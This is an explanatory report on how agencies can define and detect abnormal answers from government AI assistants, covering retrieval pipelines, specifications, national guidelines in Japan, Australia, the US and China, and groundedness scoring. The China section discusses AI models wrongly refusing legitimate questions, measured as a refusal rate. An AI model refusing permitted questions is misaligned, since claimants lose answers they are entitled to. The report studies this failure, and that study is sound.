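# Criteria for telling abnormal from normal answers in government AI services

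## What makes an answer abnormal

Government AI assistants are programs that answer questions from the public or staff, in ordinary language, about benefits, taxes, permits and other public business. Most recent ones use a large language model, which writes text one small piece (a token) at a time. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced the launch of a British example, GOV.UK Chat, in the government's mobile app on 14 May 2026. Nobody can read thousands of answers a day, so an agency that runs such a service needs criteria for deciding which answers are acceptable and which need attention. A criterion is a measurable test with a stated cut-off that sorts answers into normal and abnormal. Defining "abnormal" for such a test is harder than it seems.

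### From question to answer

A language model on its own answers from whatever it absorbed in training, which may be out of date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy: the system first fetches documents, and the model then answers from them. DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025, sets out the steps for a pilot version:

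1. Software searches the question for personal data, using fixed patterns for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds any, it rejects the question and informs the user.
2. A language model sorts the question into a category, which determines the kind of response.
3. A search index returns passages close in meaning to the question. The index held roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 web pages, and the publishing system sends it a fresh copy whenever an editor changes a page.
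4. The model writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages it used.
5. Another language model checks the draft for tone, quality and unwanted advice. The user sees the answer only if it passes.
6. A database keeps the question, the answer and the details of the model's responses for 12 months.

Guardrails are the automatic checks that run before and after the model generates an answer. A fault can enter at any step. If the index holds an old page, the model can summarise it faithfully and still give the wrong figure. A guardrail that is too strict can block a good answer. An incomplete answer is not necessarily a fault. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that when GOV.UK has no complete answer, the designers want a "partial" one that points to the nearest guidance.

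The same question can also get different answers. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. Operators can turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most likely token, but the text can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that a model given the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 distinct texts. It traces the variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers. This slightly changes the results, which occasionally changes which token is picked. All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens.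 Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are correct.

Rephrasing a question can also change the answer, because the system may retrieve different passages. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports that rephrasing short-answer questions had little effect on accuracy on average, but a claimant whose phrasing retrieves the wrong page can still get a wrong answer. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this variability as one reason why tests before release are not enough. Criteria for abnormal answers should not treat a difference between two answers as a fault in itself, or assume that identical answers are correct.

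### Two meanings of "abnormal"

In statistics, an abnormal observation is an improbable one. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as any observation x for which p⁺(x) ≤ τ, where p⁺ is the probability density of normal behaviour and τ is a threshold low enough that normal behaviour rarely falls below it. This test needs only a record of past behaviour and a way to measure how far a new case departs from it. Ruff and colleagues briefly add that people can also specify what is normal, as they do in law. In a benefits office, legislation sets the payment rate, so an answer quoting a different rate is wrong however common it is.

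The two ideas need two words. An *abnormal answer* is one that breaks the service's written specification, whether or not it is statistically unusual. An *outlier* is an answer that differs statistically from past answers, whether or not anything is wrong with it. (Ruff and colleagues, like much of the literature, use "anomaly" and "outlier" interchangeably.)

Factories have long distinguished between a stable process and one that meets its specification. *Process Capability Analysis* (Leavengood and Reeb, 2015) describes stability and the ability to meet a customer's requirements as "generally unrelated". It gives the example of a fictional maker of wooden handles, which must have a moisture content between 4% and 8%. The process is stable, with an average of 6.5% and a steady spread, so a control chart, which compares the process with its own history, gives no alarm. Yet about one reading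 in ten falls outside the specification.

The same is true of a hypothetical benefits assistant answering questions in May, in a country where the weekly payment rose from £80 to £84 in April.

| | Resembles past answers | Outlier |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the specification** | "The payment is £84 a week", to each person who asks | A correct answer to a widower abroad with a foreign pension, from a page hardly anyone needs |
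| **Breaks the specification** | "The payment is £80 a week", last year's rate, to each person who asks | A £500 grant that does not exist, with a link to an imaginary form |

A statistical test will probably flag the imaginary grant. It will also tend to flag the widower's correct answer, though people in unusual circumstances are often the ones who most need a good answer. It will pass the outdated rate every time. If the agency recorded its baseline (the behaviour of the service in a period accepted as normal) after the error began, £80 will count as normal and the first correct answer of £84 will be an outlier.

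Common wrong answers were a problem in benefits offices long before AI. *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a U.S. Supreme Court case, involved Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability annuity. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn without losing it. The specialist described a rule that Congress had repealed in 1982 and gave him an official form, correct in 1981, that stated the same rule. Richmond worked overtime as a school bus driver, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of payments, totaling $3,993.

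That advice would not have looked odd beside earlier advice from the same form. In the far larger British case, official guidance on how to average carers' fluctuating earnings did not accurately reflect the law from April 2015 to September 2025, and carers built up debts without realising that they had passed the earnings limit. DWP, the UK's benefits ministry, has committed to reviewing more than 200,000 cases, and around 25,000 carers may benefit.

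A cleverer statistical test may not do better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives reason for doubt, though its evidence here comes from image recognition. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard distance measure on its internal features to pick out pictures of dogs, which it had never seen. The measure scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifier had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so the measure placed dogs close to cats. The paper argues that such methods detect unusual features or uncertain predictions, not whether an input belongs to the familiar kind. The problem is even clearer in text. "£80 a week" and "£84 a week" differ by one character, so almost any general measure of similarity will rate them as close,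 even when only one is correct.

Testing for unusual answers is still useful because it can catch faults that no one thought to write a rule for. Ruff and colleagues point out that labelled examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and that anomalies are too varied for anyone to list in advance. An unusual answer is worth checking, but the specification determines whether it is abnormal.

That makes the specification important, especially what it treats as true. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) tested 11 general-purpose models on questions about British government services. They graded the models against answers generated from GOV.UK pages because they consider the government's website the only authoritative source. They concede that the pages change constantly, so a fixed set of reference answers goes out of date almost at once. A deeper weakness is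 that official guidance can misstate the law. In the carers' case, the UK government agrees that its guidance departed from the statutory position.

American tax guidance has a milder form of the problem. According to UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain*, law professors Leigh Osofsky and Joshua Blank found that the tax authority's plain-language publications often differed from the underlying law, for instance by downplaying exceptions. An assistant that repeated such guidance word for word would misstate the law. Whether that answer is abnormal depends on whether the specification requires answers to match the guidance or the law.

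### One answer or many

Some faults cannot be found by examining a single answer on its own. Ruff and colleagues distinguish a point anomaly, which is abnormal on its own, from a contextual anomaly, which is abnormal only in its circumstances. For example, the answer "£80 a week" was right in March but would be abnormal after the rate changed. They also describe group anomalies, which are sets of related observations that are abnormal together, although each may look normal alone.

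Some abnormalities can be found only by comparing many answers. Suppose the invented assistant's specification allows the reply "Please call the helpline", and on an ordinary day 4% of answers take that form. If the share jumps to 30% one day, something has broken, perhaps the search index, even though each reply is permissible. Similarly, suppose two claimants have the same circumstances, but the assistant tells only one of them about a hardship fund. What each answer says is true, but if the omission falls mainly on people who write in broken English, the service is treating them worse.

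A check on a single answer can stop it before the user sees it, but a check for a pattern across answers can only find one after people have received them, because it needs a log, a way to group the answers and enough of them to compare.

Good overall figures can hide bad individual answers. Majithia and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1, combining the share of its claims that the reference answer supported with its coverage of the expected facts. On a sample of 500 questions, without example answers to imitate, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median score of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81. Most answers were close to perfect and a minority were very poor, so an agency that tracked only the median would miss the poor ones.

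### What is particular to government

Wrong answers also occur outside government, as when a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong price. Government services differ in how much people trust the answer, where else they can go, and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

In user research for GOV.UK Chat, some people believed that its answers had to be accurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Others were confident that they would spot any error. After the designers rewrote the warnings, more participants understood that the tool could be wrong, but the share was still just under 80%, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024).

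A claimant has only one benefits office, unlike a dissatisfied customer, who can try another shop. It may also be getting harder to reach a person in that office. Blank and Osofsky, in *Automating Federal Agencies*, describe Trump administration proposals to replace many federal workers with automated systems such as chatbots, which might soon answer student loan questions from millions of parents and students.

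When the answer is wrong, the loss usually stays with the person who relied on it. The Supreme Court ruled against Richmond because federal money may be paid only where a statute authorises it, and an employee's bad advice cannot change that. Often nobody disputes the answer. Majithia and colleagues call the harm from misinformation in this field "likely invisible". Someone wrongly told that they do not qualify is unlikely to apply or complain, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the answers are correct.

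Public bodies also generally owe people equal treatment and, for many decisions, reasons. The duty to give reasons is hard to apply to assistants. According to DSIT's record, GOV.UK Chat only summarises guidance and neither makes nor assists decisions, so the record lists no appeal route. That describes the tool fairly, but Richmond also received only information, and he had already earned the money by the time a formal decision arrived. A claimant will get something like reasons along with an answer only if the specification requires them, for example as links to the pages behind each answer. The specification also needs a rule about patterns across answers, because no single answer can reveal unequal treatment.

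### A running example

Suppose the invented benefits assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 200 (2%) are abnormal and 9,800 are normal. The 2% is only an assumption, and the figure could be much higher under a strict specification, such as one that counts every incomplete answer as abnormal.

To find the 200, the agency uses a detector, which is a rule, classifier or model that scores each answer against a criterion. When the score reaches the cut-off, the detector attaches a flag, which marks the answer as possibly abnormal but not yet confirmed. A detector can err by missing an abnormal answer or flagging a normal one. Four figures measure the detector's performance.

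| Term | Meaning | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all answers that are in fact abnormal | 200 of 10,000, or 2% |
| Sensitivity | Share of abnormal answers that the detector flags | Flagged answers among the 200 |
| Specificity | Share of normal answers that the detector leaves unflagged | Unflagged answers among the 9,800 |
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are in fact abnormal | Abnormal answers among the day's flags |

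People often confuse sensitivity with precision. Sensitivity is the share of abnormal answers that the detector flags, while precision is the share of flagged answers that are abnormal. Precision also depends on the base rate, so when abnormal answers are rare, it can be far lower than you would expect from the other figures.

The outdated payment rate shows why the choice of criterion matters. Suppose 100 people a day ask how much the payment is, and all of them get last year's figure. Suppose also that these are half of the day's abnormal answers. A detector that flags only outliers will miss all 100, so its sensitivity cannot exceed 50%.

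We can assume the figure of 200 because the service is invented. A real agency knows which answers its detector flagged, but not which abnormal answers it missed. To estimate the base rate of abnormal answers and the detector's sensitivity, the agency needs people to grade the flagged answers and a random sample of the unflagged ones.

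## Writing down what a normal answer is

A specification is useful for testing only if two people who grade the same answer against it usually reach the same verdict. Laws and service aims are rarely precise enough for that. A benefits agency may have a duty to give accurate information, but graders could disagree about whether an answer is accurate if it gives the right deadline but leaves out the day the deadline is counted from.

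### From a duty to a test

To turn a duty into a test, an agency has to write down five things:

- the duty: the legal rule or service aim behind the test
- the quality attribute: the property an answer needs in order to meet the duty, such as accuracy
- the measure: the procedure that turns an answer into a score, or into a pass or fail
- the cut-off: the score at which an answer, or the whole service, fails
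- the owner: a named person who keeps the entry up to date and answers for it

Take the requirement "state the correct claim deadline and link to its source", and apply it to the invented benefits assistant. Suppose the regulations give people three months from the day they stop work to make a claim, and people who miss the date lose the money. For every answer to a question about when to claim, a grader checks three things:

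1. The answer gives the deadline and the day from which it runs.
2. Both match a reference table, which holds the rule in force on each date.
3. The link opens a page that states the same deadline.

The agency has to make decisions even to apply this short test. "You have three months to claim" fails the first check, because the reader cannot work out the date from it. An answer that gives the right deadline but links to the agency's home page fails the third. If the user has not said which benefit they mean, the best reply is to ask, so the specification has to list that reply as normal. Exceptions are harder to specify. If the agency accepts late claims from people who were in hospital, an answer to a general question can reasonably leave that out. The same answer to someone who mentions a hospital stay could lead them to miss out on the benefit, so it should count as abnormal.

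The source used for the reference table also determines whether answers have to match the guidance or the law. If the policy team copies the deadline from the agency's web page, the table will include any error on that page, and the assistant will pass when it repeats the error. If the team takes the deadline from the regulations, the same answer will fail, and whoever investigates will find the faulty page. Using the regulations might have exposed the faulty British guidance on carers' earnings sooner, but only if the people filling in the table had read the law correctly.

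A single answer is abnormal if it fails any of the three checks. The agency also needs a cut-off for the service as a whole. In a test of 400 questions, it might accept up to eight bad links but no wrong deadlines, because a bad link usually wastes a few minutes while a wrong deadline can lose someone months of payments. The regulations set the deadline but not these limits, so someone has to choose and justify them.

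The owner matters most when the rules change. The head of policy for the benefit is a sensible owner for the deadline, because that person should be among the first to hear about new regulations. If they update the table a week late, the detector will flag correct answers and pass outdated ones for that week.

The same five entries work for other duties, including those that concern patterns across many answers. All the figures in this table are invented.

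| Duty or aim | Quality attribute | Measure | Cut-off for the service | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations set a claim deadline | Accuracy | Deadline and start date match the reference table | Any mismatch in 400 test questions | Head of policy for the benefit |
| People can check what the assistant tells them | Traceability | Link opens a page that states the deadline | More than 8 failures in 400 | Content manager |
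| People in the same position get the same help | Equal treatment | 200 pairs of questions with the same facts, one in fluent English and one in broken English | More than 4 pairs in which only one answer mentions the hardship fund | Head of service |
| People get an answer without having to phone | Availability | Share of the day's answers that only give the helpline number | More than 8% | Operations manager |

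### Japan's guideline

Japanese ministries must follow a guideline known as DS-920. The current version is デジタル社会推進会議幹事会's *行政の進化と革新のための生成AIの調達・利活用に係るガイドライン* (2026). A government committee on digital policy adopted it on 12 June 2026, and most of it took effect on 1 September. It covers how ministries buy and use generative AI, both for their own staff and for services to the public.

DS-920 divides the work among officials. Each ministry has a chief AI officer, who oversees all its AI systems. A "planner" decides what a system is for and buys it, and a "provider" runs it after release. Outside companies usually build the systems, and the guideline applies to them only through their contracts.

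The guideline's central term is "expected quality". The planner has to confirm before release that the system meets it, and the provider has to check afterwards that it still does. These checks require a definition, but the guideline neither gives one nor directly orders ministries to write their own. The closest it comes is an example in the procurement checklist, which suggests defining the expected quality for use in a chat and then measuring whether the system meets it. Ministries and vendors don't have to follow the example, so a ministry with only a vague idea of a good answer could probably comply on paper.

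The provisions on testing are more concrete. Before release, the planner writes test scenarios that fit the system's purpose and runs them. The guideline suggests checking the results for bias, answers that are taboo in the field, and departures from the purchase specification. It also suggests combining different kinds of independent testers, including red teams, who deliberately try to make the system misbehave. Planners who cannot write the scenarios alone can interview users or consult the developers, and members of the public may help to test a public service. Public testers could be valuable for a benefits assistant, because claimants describe their circumstances in ways that officials would not think of.

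After release, the provider monitors the answers. The suggested methods are spot checks of logged questions and answers, and surveys of users. DS-920 does not specify a sample size, though the size greatly affects how many abnormal answers a spot check finds. A check of 50 answers from the benefits assistant would contain one abnormal answer on average, while a check of 500 would contain about ten, enough to begin to see what kinds of fault occur.

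The 2026 revision added a rule that the provider must recheck quality, bias, security and running costs after a major model update or extensive further training, before users get the new version. The provider may take the system's purpose and the cost into account, and the rule does not define how large an update must be to count as major. The rule would also miss the outdated payment rate in the running example, because that error came from a change in the law.

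### What the procurement checklist measures

The procurement checklist contains 33 requirements for vendors, and planners should normally put the basic ones into the tender. Each requirement comes with suggested measures, which vendors may replace. Some of these measures produce scores that an agency could use as criteria, but they differ in what they can detect. For example, if the correct rate is £84 a week, one measure might catch the error in the answer "£80 a week" while another misses it.

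| Requirement | Suggested measure | Would it catch "£80 a week"? |
|---|---|---|
| Limit harmful output | A harmfulness score, which expresses as a number how offensive or otherwise harmful an answer is | No, because the answer is polite |
| Prevent false information | Agreement between the answer and the retrieved text | Only if the retrieved page has the new rate |
| Prevent false information | Agreement between the correct answer and the retrieved text | Yes, if the page is out of date and the tester knows the new rate |
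| Prevent false information | Agreement with a different model's answer to the same factual question | Perhaps, but the other model may also have learned the old rate |
| Give stable output | Consistency when testers repeat a question, reword it or add typing errors | No, because the assistant is consistently wrong |
| Be easy to understand | Scores for fluency and readability | No |

Another suggestion addresses the cause more directly and doesn't require a score. Testers check that the documents the system searches and the answers they grade against are factual. For the benefits assistant, someone would compare the rate on the page with the rate in the regulations.

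Some requirements, such as limiting harmful bias and unjust discrimination, become standard only when the general public uses the service. A suggested test is to ask questions in which a person's attributes should not affect the answer, and check that they don't. The hardship-fund test in the earlier table works the same way.

DS-920 sets no numerical cut-off for any of these measures. A vendor can report a harmfulness score, but the checklist gives no passing mark and no standard way to calculate the score. This fits the rest of the guideline, which tells officials to adjust the requirements to the type of system, the stage of the project and the level of risk. In one of its examples, a tool for searching large numbers of documents inside a ministry may not need controls on harmful or false information. That example is questionable because an official can pass on a wrong result, much as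 the Navy specialist passed an old form to Charles Richmond.

### What a vendor can promise

The contract checklist that accompanies the guideline explains why a ministry may struggle to get its vendor to commit to an accuracy level. A contract can require the vendor either to achieve the expected quality or to do specified work towards it. A note on this choice warns that promising accuracy above a stated level may be difficult where performance depends on the model itself, because the training data and the underlying model affect the result. In that case, it recommends buying technical help to improve the system instead of a guaranteed outcome.

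Other parts of the system are easier to specify. They include the search database, the filters on questions and answers, and the system prompt, which is the standing instructions that the model receives with each question. But the note treats tuning a system prompt as work whose outcome is hard to define in advance. A vendor can promise to deliver test scenarios and a prompt with an agreed structure and maximum length more easily than it can promise that the prompt will make 98% of answers correct.

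This leaves much of the risk with the ministry, but the ministry can still set its own cut-off and decline to launch a system that gets too many deadlines wrong, whatever the vendor guarantees. Under another item in the checklist, the contract should require the vendor to limit the damage, find the cause and correct it if quality later falls. (Serious failures, which the guideline calls "risk cases", also go through a separate reporting chain.) The contract requirement is hard to enforce if nobody has written down the expected quality, since the vendor can argue that the system is working as agreed.

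### Australia and the United States

Australia's technical standard for government AI also leaves the numbers to agencies, but it is clearer about timing. Under *Statement 38*, which covers continuing tests and monitoring, agencies must monitor performance and drift using "pre-defined metrics". Drift is a change over time in the questions, the source documents or the model's behaviour that makes the baseline out of date. Defining the metrics in advance matters because an agency could otherwise wait for the results and choose the metrics on which it does well. But an agency could still define a metric, such as the number of broken links, without setting a cut-off for how many are too many.

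*Statement 38* contains twelve criteria, ranging from error rates to running costs. Agencies must test periodically after deployment and make sure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene. Statement 39 covers incidents. *Statement 38* also suggests that agencies look for missing data, for example by checking whether some groups are not using the system at all. A review of logged answers would miss, for example, people with little English who had given up on the benefits assistant.

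The main American rules, in White House memorandum M-25-21, put more weight on consequences. The memorandum was issued on 3 April 2025, according to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an entry in the AI policy database AGORA. It requires seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists testing before deployment, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring first. The tests must simulate expected real-world outcomes, according to Mondaq's *White House memorandum elaborates on prior executive order*. If a system does not perform "at an appropriate level", the agency must have a plan to stop using it until it complies. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* reports that agencies had 365 days to document their compliance and must publicly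 disclose any waivers.

This strong sanction depends on a loose standard, because "appropriate" sets no measurable threshold. Agencies also determine which of their uses are high-impact. The minimum practices address risks from AI that helps to "inform, influence, decide, or execute" a decision or action. A benefits assistant informs what claimants do, but an agency could argue that the assistant plays no part in the agency's own decisions and is therefore not high-impact.

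None of these rules specifies which measures an agency should trust, and researchers have not settled the question. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They concluded that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring deployed AI were still "nascent". Their report collects what practitioners said and wrote but does not compare methods experimentally, so it is better evidence that the field is immature than that any one measure is reliable or unreliable.

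The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether it provides consistent service across its infrastructure
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it withstands attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows the relevant rules
- large-scale impacts: whether it promotes human flourishing

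A specification for answers leaves out much of what these categories cover. The test for claim deadlines covers only functionality and some of compliance. An assistant could pass it every day and still be unavailable each Monday morning, or users could mistake its general information for a decision on their claim. The agency needs separate criteria for such faults, and some will require evidence from outside the answer log.

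### China's numerical standards

China has instead set numerical criteria nationally. Its rules cover generative AI services offered to the public, most of which are unrelated to government. The first set was *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), technical document TC260-003 from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. It is available in English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), translated by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in the United States.

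Both documents list 31 risks, including incitement to subvert the state, various kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and privacy violations. A provider builds a bank of test questions about these risks, gives the model a random sample and counts the answers that contain none of the 31. It also tests refusals with two more banks, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer.

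| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the bank on the 31 risks | At least 2,000 questions | At least 2,000 questions |
| Sample from that bank | At least 1,000 questions each for human, keyword and classifier checks | At least 1,000 questions each for human and automated checks |
| Answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Sample for each refusal test | At least 300 questions | At least 300 questions |
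| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | At least 95% | At least 95% |
| Refusals of questions the model should answer | At most 5% | At most 5% |

The national standard includes the 90% pass rate in its main requirements but puts the refusal rates in an appendix of reference methods. The main requirements of an earlier draft from May 2024, reproduced in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did not include a pass rate.

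Under the 2024 document, providers assess themselves or hire an outside evaluator, and submit the assessment report when they file their service with the authorities. TC260 also requires signatures from the people responsible, including the organisation's legal representative. This is close to having a named owner for each criterion, but the signatories are responsible for the assessment as a whole.

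The 90% pass rate applies to the model's raw output, before any filter removes bad answers, and to questions about known risks. It therefore does not mean that one in ten ordinary users may receive a harmful answer.

More seriously, the pooled figure can hide a model's failure on a single risk. The minimum for some risks, including violations of privacy, is 20 questions out of 2,000, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them. A model could violate someone's privacy in all ten answers and still score 99% if it got everything else right. A separate cut-off for each risk would prevent this, but it would need many more questions per risk to give a reliable result.

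For a government assistant, the larger problem is that neither document sets a figure for factual accuracy. Providers only have to take technical measures to reduce errors. The 31 risks include inaccuracy only for services with higher safety needs, such as medical or financial information, and only where the content is grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge or mainstream opinion. The benefits assistant could answer every question about the rate with last year's "£80 a week" and still pass, because that figure does not contradict science and most people would find it plausible.

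### National numbers or criteria for each service

The main advantage of a national cut-off is that the body launching an assistant cannot lower it. An agency that sets its own is tempted to choose one that its system already meets. The two Chinese refusal rates also work well together, because the 5% limit on wrongful refusals prevents a provider from scoring well on safety by refusing almost everything.

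Each provider writes its own test questions, so two companies can both report 92% after tests of very different difficulty. This weakens the argument that written criteria make results comparable. CSET doubts whether the stricter parts of the national standard can be enforced, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

A single figure will also suit some services better than others. If the benefits assistant refused 5% of 10,000 proper questions a day, 500 people would get no answer, compared with 200 who receive an abnormal one. An agency with a well-staffed telephone line might accept that, but 5% would be far too high for an agency that has closed its line, and a national committee cannot know which situation applies.

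Accuracy is even harder to regulate with one number. Requiring every assistant to be 98% accurate would mean little until someone had decided whether leaving out the hospital exception counts as an error. The same assistant might score 98% under one definition and 85% under another. Only people who know the benefit and its claimants can make those decisions sensibly, and some services already have their own criteria, such as the six for GOV.UK Chat. The immaturity of the methods that Rao and colleagues describe is another reason not to set a national accuracy figure yet.

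Criteria set service by service are therefore the better basis for judging accuracy, but national rules should control how agencies set them. Japan's guideline shows the risk of leaving this open, since it bases its checks on an expected quality that a ministry may never properly define. A better rule would require each agency to write down its measures and cut-offs before testing, including a minimum sample size and limits on both kinds of refusal error. The agency would also have to publish them, as American agencies must publish their waivers, so that outsiders could challenge a lax cut-off. A few faults could still have a national limit because they mean the same thing in every service. For example, revealing another person's bank details is as much a failure in a tax office as in a benefits office, and an agency should not be free to set its own tolerance for it.

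## Checking an answer against its sources

The benefits assistant's reference table covers only a few facts, such as the payment rate and the claim deadline. Answers contain many other claims, and no agency can write down the correct version of them all. Software can still compare an answer with the documents the assistant retrieved. Groundedness is the degree to which those documents support the answer's claims. The Government Digital Service made it one of six criteria for GOV.UK Chat, where it means that answers "strictly follow" the retrieved GOV.UK content.

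Models sometimes fail this test even when given the right document. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites Vectara's public leaderboard, which measures how often models' summaries of documents contain hallucinations, meaning content that the document does not support. In the October 2026 results, the latest model from each of Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic hallucinated in between 6.5% and 19.2% of its summaries. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate of 5.6%. Vectara counts hallucinations with an automatic detector, so these rates are estimates.

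### From claims to a score

Suppose a woman who has just stopped work because of illness asks the benefits assistant how to claim. It replies: "You can claim if you stopped work because of illness. The payment is £84 a week. You can apply online. You will need your last payslip. You have six months from the day you stop work to claim." The retrieved page supports all of this except the deadline, which is three months. A groundedness check has four steps:

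1. Split the answer into claims, each of which can be true or false on its own. This answer has five.
2. Match each claim to the retrieved passages that bear on it, usually by shared words or closeness in meaning.
3. Decide whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do not mention it. Here they support four claims and contradict the fifth.
4. Combine the verdicts into a score.

The usual score is a simple share:

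groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Some detectors give each claim a probability of being supported instead of a yes or no. *HalluScan* (2026) averages these probabilities and subtracts the result from 1 to get a hallucination score. If an answer's five claims had probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.05, the average would be 0.77 and the score 0.23.

The way the software splits an answer into claims affects the result. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used fixed rules, which left "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" as one claim. The source supported the prison term but not the date, so the detector rejected both. Splitting too finely can inflate the score. Majithia and colleagues report that language models tend to find two or three more claims than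 people do. If the model splits the benefits assistant's last sentence into "there is a deadline", "it runs from the day you stop work" and "it is six months", six of seven claims are supported and the score rises to 0.86, although the answer has not changed. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter was used for each.

Matching can also fail. *HalluScan* compares each claim with only the most relevant passage, which may not be enough if a page gives a deadline in one paragraph and its starting date in another. Mulakkayala and colleagues avoided this by also giving their detector the full source.

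Many benchmarks merge "contradicts the source" and "is not mentioned in the source" into one verdict, "not supported". An agency should keep them apart because they have different causes. A contradiction suggests that the model misread the page. A claim that the page does not mention probably came from the model's training and may well be true, but it still breaks the specification of a service like GOV.UK Chat, which, according to DSIT, instructs its model to ignore its training data.

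### When the unsupported claim is the deadline

A woman who relies on this answer and claims in the fifth month will lose the money, even though the answer scores 0.8. A harmless answer could score almost the same. If the assistant had given the right deadline but added that the form takes ten minutes, which the page does not mention, five of its six claims would be supported, for a score of 0.83.

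Long answers make this worse. An answer that makes 25 claims and gets only the deadline wrong still scores 0.96. Long answers are common. Claude-4.5-Haiku, one of the models Majithia and colleagues tested, made on average almost 17 more claims than the reference answer.

One remedy is to weight claims by importance and divide the total weight of the supported claims by the total weight of all claims. If the deadline has a weight of 5 and every other claim a weight of 1, the answer with the wrong deadline scores 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. The answer with the invented ten minutes scores 9 ÷ 10, or 0.90. Weighting reduces the effect of padding but doesn't eliminate it. In the answer with 25 claims, the wrong deadline still leaves a score of 24 ÷ 29, or 0.83.

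The alternative is to fail the answer if any critical claim fails. For a benefits office, the critical claims might be amounts, deadlines, eligibility conditions and where to send the form. The ordinary share can then apply to everything else. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) used a similar rule within each claim, telling their detectors to reject a claim if any materially important part of it was wrong or missing from the evidence.

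This rule suits benefits advice better than weighting, because no number of correct details makes up for a missed deadline. But it creates more false alarms. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 18% of supported claims, which is typical of the results below, and that its errors are independent. A correct answer with three critical claims will then fail 45% of the time. The software also has to recognise which claims are critical. Dates and amounts are easy to find, but a condition of eligibility can be harder because it may depend on a single word such as "unless".

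### Three kinds of detector

Entailment models are small language models trained to decide whether one text implies another. They are fast and cost little to run, but they perform poorly when a verdict takes several steps of reasoning. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 general models with MiniCheck, a small model built for checking claims. On a set of complex claims, MiniCheck had a macro F1 score of 59.3 out of 100, while OpenAI's o1, given nine worked examples, scored 75.1. Macro F1 gives equal weight to supported and unsupported claims. Applying benefit rules often takes this kind of multi-step reasoning, for instance when a claimant must meet two of three conditions.

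An LLM judge is a language model told to grade another model's answers against written criteria. It costs more and has its own biases, but the agency can write the rules in ordinary words. Some newer designs generate no text. "Decision models", which several companies released in 2026, return only a choice and a probability. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has a model read the sources, question and answer, then applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activations. This separated grounded from ungrounded answers considerably better than asking the same model whether the answer was grounded.

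*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) examines the mistakes models make when checking claims in LLM-AggreFact, a widely used collection of claims and documents. The most common mistake was to be misled by words that the claim and the document share. For example, a benefits page might give people three months to claim from the day they stop work, and three months to appeal from the date of a decision. A model that relies on shared words could accept an answer that gives the wrong starting date for either deadline. The next most common mistake was failing to combine evidence from different places. On mathematical claims, 43% of the errors were in arithmetic.

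Ordinary software does not make arithmetic errors, so it is the better tool for claims that have an exact answer.

| Claim | Exact check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Open it and confirm that it leads to a retrieved page | The page does not support the sentence beside the link |
| Date or amount | Search the retrieved passages for the same figure | The figure is on the page but is the rate for couples |
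| Sum | Recalculate it | The arithmetic is right but starts from the wrong rate |
| Form number | Look it up in the list of current forms | The form exists but is for another benefit |

These checks can reject supported claims if their rules are too strict. Hobbs and Hinson's GauntletScore combines the verdicts of several models and then compares the numbers in each claim with those in the source. The number rule correctly rejected 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. This could happen with benefits if a page gives £84 a week and the answer gives £168 a fortnight, because a search for "168" would find nothing. The rule needs to allow for conversions and rounding.

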